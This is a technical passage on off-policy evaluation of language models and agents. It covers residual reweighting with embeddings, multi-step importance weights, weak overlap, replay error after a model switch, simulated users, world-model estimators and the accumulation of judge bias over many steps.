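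Compressing the bge-m3 embeddings to 64 dimensions instead of 128 raised OTROPE's error for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 0.010 to 0.076 with the trained combination and from 0.013 to 0.106 with the majority vote. Prediction-powered inference had errors of 0.080 and 0.108, so reweighting with 64 dimensions had almost no benefit. The smoothing parameter $\lambda$ mattered less. For GPT-4 with 1,600 labels, the error stayed between 0.042 and 0.054 as $\lambda$ varied from 0.05 to 0.10. An evaluator who didn't know the true value couldn't directly tell which embedding or number of dimensions to trust.

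The earlier simulation with lists of numbers shows how well OTROPE can do with a good embedding, since the embedding contained exactly the features that determined the reward. At the smallest distance between the policies, OTROPE's error was 0.24, a quarter of the doubly robust estimator's. At the largest distance, its error was 6.2, about two-thirds of the error with equal weights, so even the right features could not compensate for the lack of overlap. Prediction-powered inference did slightly better than OTROPE when the policies' responses had the same average but differed in spread.

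### Why weighting residuals can help

The doubly robust estimator also weights residuals, but it uses the probabilities of exact texts, so its correction for long responses is usually close to zero. OTROPE's weights sum to 1, so its correction always lies between the smallest and largest observed residuals. This correction can't shrink to zero just because the new model would never repeat the old responses word for word.

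Weighting residuals also works better than weighting labels. For the mixture of Claude and human writers, the error was 0.26 when the transport weights were applied to the human labels without a judge, and 0.07 when they were applied to the residuals. Xiang and colleagues explain that a judge captures much of the variation in quality, so the residuals should vary more smoothly than the labels. A neighbor's residual can then be a good estimate of the judge's error on a response, even if the neighbor's label is a poor estimate of that response's quality. The help desk's reply A shows that this isn't guaranteed.

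For this mixture, prediction-powered inference, which uses equal weights, achieves more than four-fifths of OTROPE's improvement over the judges' uncorrected scores. The transport weights therefore contributed less than a fifth of the improvement, though they contributed more on Chatbot Arena.

When the weights carry little information and are nearly equal, weighting the old model's rewards gives roughly the old model's average reward, as happened with smoothed importance weights. Weighting the residuals instead gives roughly the prediction-powered inference estimate, which still uses the judge's scores on the new model's own responses.

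Uneven weights make the estimate noisier, as they do for IPS. If the nearest neighbors of all the new responses were the same 50 labeled responses, each matched to an equal number of new ones, the effective sample size would be 50 however many labels the evaluator had. With yes/no labels whose residuals have a standard deviation of 0.45, the correction would have a standard error of 0.06. Reygner and Touboul also study weights that divide each new response's weight equally among its $k$ nearest neighbors. A larger $k$ averages out more of the noise, but the additional neighbors are farther away, so the judge's errors on them are less likely to match its error on the new response.

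## Conversations and agent tasks with many steps

So far, each record has held one action and one reward. In a conversation or an agent task, each action also changes what comes next. Suppose the old help-desk model told a customer to restart her computer, and she answered that it hadn't helped. If the new model asks for the error code instead, her recorded answer no longer fits. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who corrects a coding agent for committing a change too early. A new agent that waits would never have received that message. The evaluator can still generate and score the new model's first response, but the log contains no user reply or tool output that follows from it.

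### Weights that multiply over steps

Let the history $h_t$ be everything the agent has seen by step $t$: the task, its earlier actions, and the replies or tool outputs that followed them. The agent takes action $a_t$ with probability $\pi(a_t\mid h_t)$ and earns reward $r_t$, and the policy value is now the expected total reward over $T$ steps. *Per-step importance weighting* estimates it as

$$\hat V = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\prod_{k=1}^{t} w_{i,k}\Big)\,r_{i,t},\qquad w_{i,k}=\frac{\pi(a_{i,k}\mid h_{i,k})}{\pi_0(a_{i,k}\mid h_{i,k})}.$$

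The probabilities of the user's replies and the tools' outputs cancel out of the weights because, for a given history and action, they are the same under both policies. A reward can't depend on later actions, so it is multiplied only by the weights up to its own step. At the first help desk, a detailed reply has a weight of 3 and a short one has a weight of 0.5. If a conversation has a detailed reply followed by a short one, its first reward is multiplied by 3 and its second by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

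At that help desk, the average squared weight for one step is 2. If every step is like this, the average squared product of the weights after ten steps is $2^{10}$, or 1,024, so 1,000 logged conversations carry about as much information about the tenth reward as one unweighted conversation. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the squared error of per-step weighting can grow as $2^T$ over $T$ steps, even with self-normalized weights. For language models, each step's weight is itself a product over the tokens of a message, so the weights are extreme from the first step.

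*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) derives conditions under which the variance grows at most polynomially with the number of steps. Discounting later rewards can help, but here the discount would have to reduce a reward's value by about 30% per step to offset the growing weights. In an agent task, the reward usually comes at the end, when the product has the most factors.

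Unsupported actions accumulate too. If 5% of the new agent's actions at each step are ones the old agent never takes, 64% of the new agent's 20-step runs contain at least one. A judge could annotate such an action, but the annotation would have to account for everything that might follow.

Some evaluators avoid multiplying importance weights across turns by treating each turn as a separate decision. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) does this for a coach's choice of tool and style, and explicitly makes no claim to an unbiased estimate of long-run value. The result applies to changing the coach's choice at one turn in conversations otherwise guided by the old policy.

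### Weak overlap when states recur

The product also disappears if the future depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent reached that state. Researchers call such a problem a Markov decision process. In a simple queue, for example, the next length depends on the current length and on who arrives. The weight of a record is then

$$\omega(s_t)\,\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \omega(s)=\frac{p_\pi(s)}{p_{\pi_0}(s)},$$

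where $p_\pi(s)$ is how often policy $\pi$ visits state $s$ in the long run. But $\omega$ can still be enormous. If the new policy attracts more customers, it produces long queues that the old policy hardly ever saw.

Mehrabi and Wager (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap*, clip the state weight $\omega$ in a doubly robust estimator, using a threshold that rises with the number of recorded steps, $N$. They describe overlap with a number $\delta$, where the probability that $\omega$ exceeds $z$ falls at least as fast as $z^{-(1+\delta)}$. If $\delta$ is above 1, the squared error shrinks as $1/N$, as it would with bounded weights. If $\delta$ is below 1, the squared error shrinks as $N^{-2\delta/(1+\delta)}$ with a threshold of $N^{1/(1+\delta)}$. With $\delta = 0.5$, reducing the squared error tenfold takes about 32 times as much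 data instead of 10. Both rates require good estimates of the state weights and of future rewards.

The overlap depends on how quickly the influence of the past fades. Mehrabi and Wager prove that if no action has a weight above $C$ and the influence of the starting state shrinks by a factor of $e$ every $t_0$ steps, $\delta$ is at least $1/(t_0\ln C)$. With $C = 2$, this bound is 1.44 for $t_0 = 1$ and 0.48 for $t_0 = 3$. They also show that no estimator can guarantee a faster rate for all processes of this kind, apart from a logarithmic factor at $\delta = 1$. In simulated queues, clipping gave much smaller errors than the ordinary doubly robust estimator, but both used the exact state weights, which an analyst would have to estimate.

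The bound $C$ rules out unsupported actions. Conversations also rarely return to an earlier state, because what happens next can depend on the whole history. If the state is the history, $\omega(h_t)$ is the product of the earlier step weights, and clipping it causes the bias described for single responses.

### Replay after a switch of model

Many evaluators leave out the weights and replay the log as if the new actions had changed nothing. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) measured the resulting error for *routers*, programs that choose which language model handles each step of a task. The test used two small models, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 14B, on programming problems from SWE-bench Verified. One model worked on a problem for up to 50 steps. Gonuguntla then executed the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment to rebuild it as it was 30% or 70% of the way through the run, and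 let a model continue from there.

The other model continued the run in one branch, and the original model continued it in a control branch, which shows how much a run changes without a switch. Only one of 11,702 repeated commands returned a different code, so the rebuilding was accurate. In the table, edit distance is the share of later commands that must change to turn one run into the other. Valid states are the share of the original run's later steps that came before the first difference between the runs. At those steps, a replay would still describe the right situation.

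| Switch | Point of switch | Edit distance, control | Edit distance, switch | Valid states, control | Valid states, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large | 30% | 0.67 | 0.94 | 27% | 3% |
| Small to large | 70% | 0.49 | 0.75 | 63% | 34% |
| Large to small | 30% | 0.23 | 0.90 | 74% | 8% |
| Large to small | 70% | 0.16 | 0.61 | 86% | 39% |

After an early switch, the first command differed in about three quarters of runs. Without a switch, it differed in 35% of the small model's runs and 6% of the large one's, although both models always took the most probable token. The measure counts two commands as different even if they do the same thing, so it overstates the practical difference, including in the controls.

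Gonuguntla also predicted the result of each switch from the second model's own logged attempt at the problem. The predictions agreed with the live results in 97% to 100% of cases, but only because almost every run failed. No success was predicted correctly. The predictions missed three real successes and included two that didn't happen, so always predicting failure would have produced three errors instead of five. The predicted code changes were also very different from the real ones, with a similarity of at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

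Five cases are too few to estimate how often replay gets a score wrong, and the study didn't test whether replay ranks routers wrongly. The original runs solved at most 3% of the problems. More capable agents could reach the same fix through different steps, so their scores might differ less than their actions.

### Replaying and simulating the user

Replaying earlier conversations can leave the average score nearly unchanged but give the wrong result in many individual cases. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations where a simulated user gradually changes the requirements. On 200 matched cases, the pass rate was 36.5% when the user reacted to the model, 35.0% when the user's turns came from an earlier conversation, and 32.5% when the model wrote only the final answer to an existing conversation.

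They then selected cases that one model had passed and another had failed. When the failing model received the user turns from the passing model's conversation, 46% of its failures became passes. The reverse exchange changed 54% of passes to failures. When models received user turns from their own earlier conversations, only 3.6% of results changed. Changes in opposite directions largely cancel in an average, but each one moves a model's result toward that of the model that produced the log, so replay can hide the difference the evaluator wants to measure. The rates apply to cases where the models disagreed and would probably be lower across all conversations.

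Kim and colleagues instead build a simulated user from each recorded session with a coding agent. A language model extracts what the user wanted, what made them accept or reject work, and what prompted each request. After each of the new agent's turns, the simulator checks which criteria the agent has met, updates the list of open requests and writes a reply in the user's style.

On 89 sessions, a judge rated the similarity of the simulated replies to the real ones at 53 out of 100 for single replies and 45 for three in a row. To test whether the simulator adapts, the researchers compared an agent told to avoid the actions the real user had objected to with one told to repeat them. The agent told to avoid them won 66% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. With three other simulators, it won 51% to 56%. One of these could send only the user's recorded messages, and in 96% of its replays it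 at some point just accepted the work or told the agent to continue. The new simulator rarely did this, but in 52% of its replays it asked for work the real user never requested.

Requests that the simulated user invents can lower the agent's score. Kim and colleagues multiply the share of goals the agent met by (r + 1)/(s + 1), where r and s are the numbers of messages the real and simulated users sent after the opening request. If the real user sent three and the simulated user sends five, the agent loses a third of its score, even if the simulator invented the two extra requests.

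### Simulating the environment

A simulated user is enough if the evaluator can restart everything else, as with a code repository. For environments that are expensive or risky to run, *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) trains a *world model*, which predicts how the environment responds to each action. The method needs logged observations, actions, rewards and endings, which the paper takes from 256 to 744 runs per environment. It also needs access to the new agent's internals, but not the old agent's probabilities.

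An encoder first compresses each observation into a short list of numbers. A diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, then learns to produce the next observation's numbers from the history and the latest action. Other components learn to predict the reward and when the task ends. A small adapter, fitted to each new agent, turns the numbers into input the agent can use.

Each simulated run starts from a logged first observation. The new agent chooses an action, the world model generates the next observation, and the two alternate for up to 30 steps. While removing noise from each generated observation, the method steers it toward observations that make the agent's predicted next actions more probable. The main text defines the estimate as the sum of predicted rewards in each run, averaged over runs. The algorithm in the appendix instead averages how close each run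 came to a stored set of successful states.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on four environments, which involve answering questions, doing science experiments, household tasks and shopping. They made policies of different quality by replacing 0% to 100% of an agent's actions with random ones. The rank correlation between estimated and true values averaged 0.82 over six tests, compared with 0.48 for self-normalized IPS, −0.15 for the doubly robust estimator and −0.61 for IPS. The estimates themselves were far too high:

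| Environment | Truth, no random actions | Estimate | Truth, all random | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions) | 0.165 | 0.508 | 0.065 | 0.364 |
| ALFWorld (household), third training round | 0.250 | 0.792 | 0.000 | 0.778 |
| WebShop (shopping) | 0.073 | 0.484 | 0.032 | 0.458 |

The ranking was also easy, since assuming that more random actions are always worse gives an average rank correlation of 0.93 in the five tests with a single agent, compared with 0.82 for the world model. Liu and colleagues removed this shortcut from one baseline, which had scored about 0.9 in every test because its formula automatically gives lower values as the share of random actions rises. Results also varied widely on the household tasks, where one agent's rank correlation ranged from −0.50 to 1.00 across five repetitions.

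The method assumes that the new agent will encounter situations like those in the logs. Its world model keeps simulated observations close to logged ones, so if the new agent deletes an important file and no logged agent did, the simulated observations will probably still resemble those in the logs. The method also distinguishes at most 256 actions per environment. For HotpotQA, its only categories are searching, looking up, finishing and anything else, so it counts searches for different things as the same action.

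The steering has a weak theoretical basis. A real environment's response depends on the history and the action, not on what the agent is likely to do afterwards. With a perfect world model, it would therefore be enough to let the agent choose its own actions, and steering would add bias. Liu and colleagues argue that their formula gives the new agent's true distribution in this case, but their proof leaves out the old policy's probabilities, weighting logged runs by $\pi$ instead of $\pi/\pi_0$. At the first help desk, this would give the short reply a probability of 0.73 instead of 0.4. Steering did help in practice, perhaps because it compensates for flaws in the world model. Removing it lowered the rank correlation on WebShop from 0.90 to 0.30.

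### Judge errors over many steps

All of these methods also need rewards. If a judge supplied the logged rewards, a world model learns to predict the judge's scores, bias included. With per-step weighting and full support, the estimate's expected value is

$$V(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} b(h_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The sum of rewards has only one term if the judge scores just the outcome. If it scores every step, a constant bias in its scores adds up in proportion to the number of steps. The total bias then cancels in a comparison of two policies only if both take the same number of steps, whereas with single responses a constant bias always cancels.

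Suppose agent A solves 70% of tasks in 10 steps each and agent B solves 60% in 20 steps. The true step rewards add up to 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failed one, and the judge scores everything 0.02 too high:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Judge scores the outcome | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Judge scores every step | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Dividing each total by the number of steps would equalize the bias, but it would also favor short runs regardless of their results. Random errors accumulate more slowly than bias. If they are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1 per step, their sum over 20 steps has a standard deviation of 0.45, and averaging over 1,000 unweighted runs reduces this to 0.014.

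If a task counts as solved only when the judge accepts every step, wrongly rejected steps lower the scores of long runs more than those of short runs. A judge that accepts 98% of correct steps, with independent errors, passes 82% of flawless 10-step runs but 67% of flawless 20-step runs.

Scoring the outcome, as both Chen and colleagues and Kim and colleagues do, avoids this accumulation. Chen and colleagues' automated verdicts on final answers matched human verdicts in 88% to 90% of the cases they checked. An agent's remarks during a task can be a poor guide to the result. In one logged WebShop run, the agent wrote that the products on the page didn't match the request, bought one anyway and received the full score.
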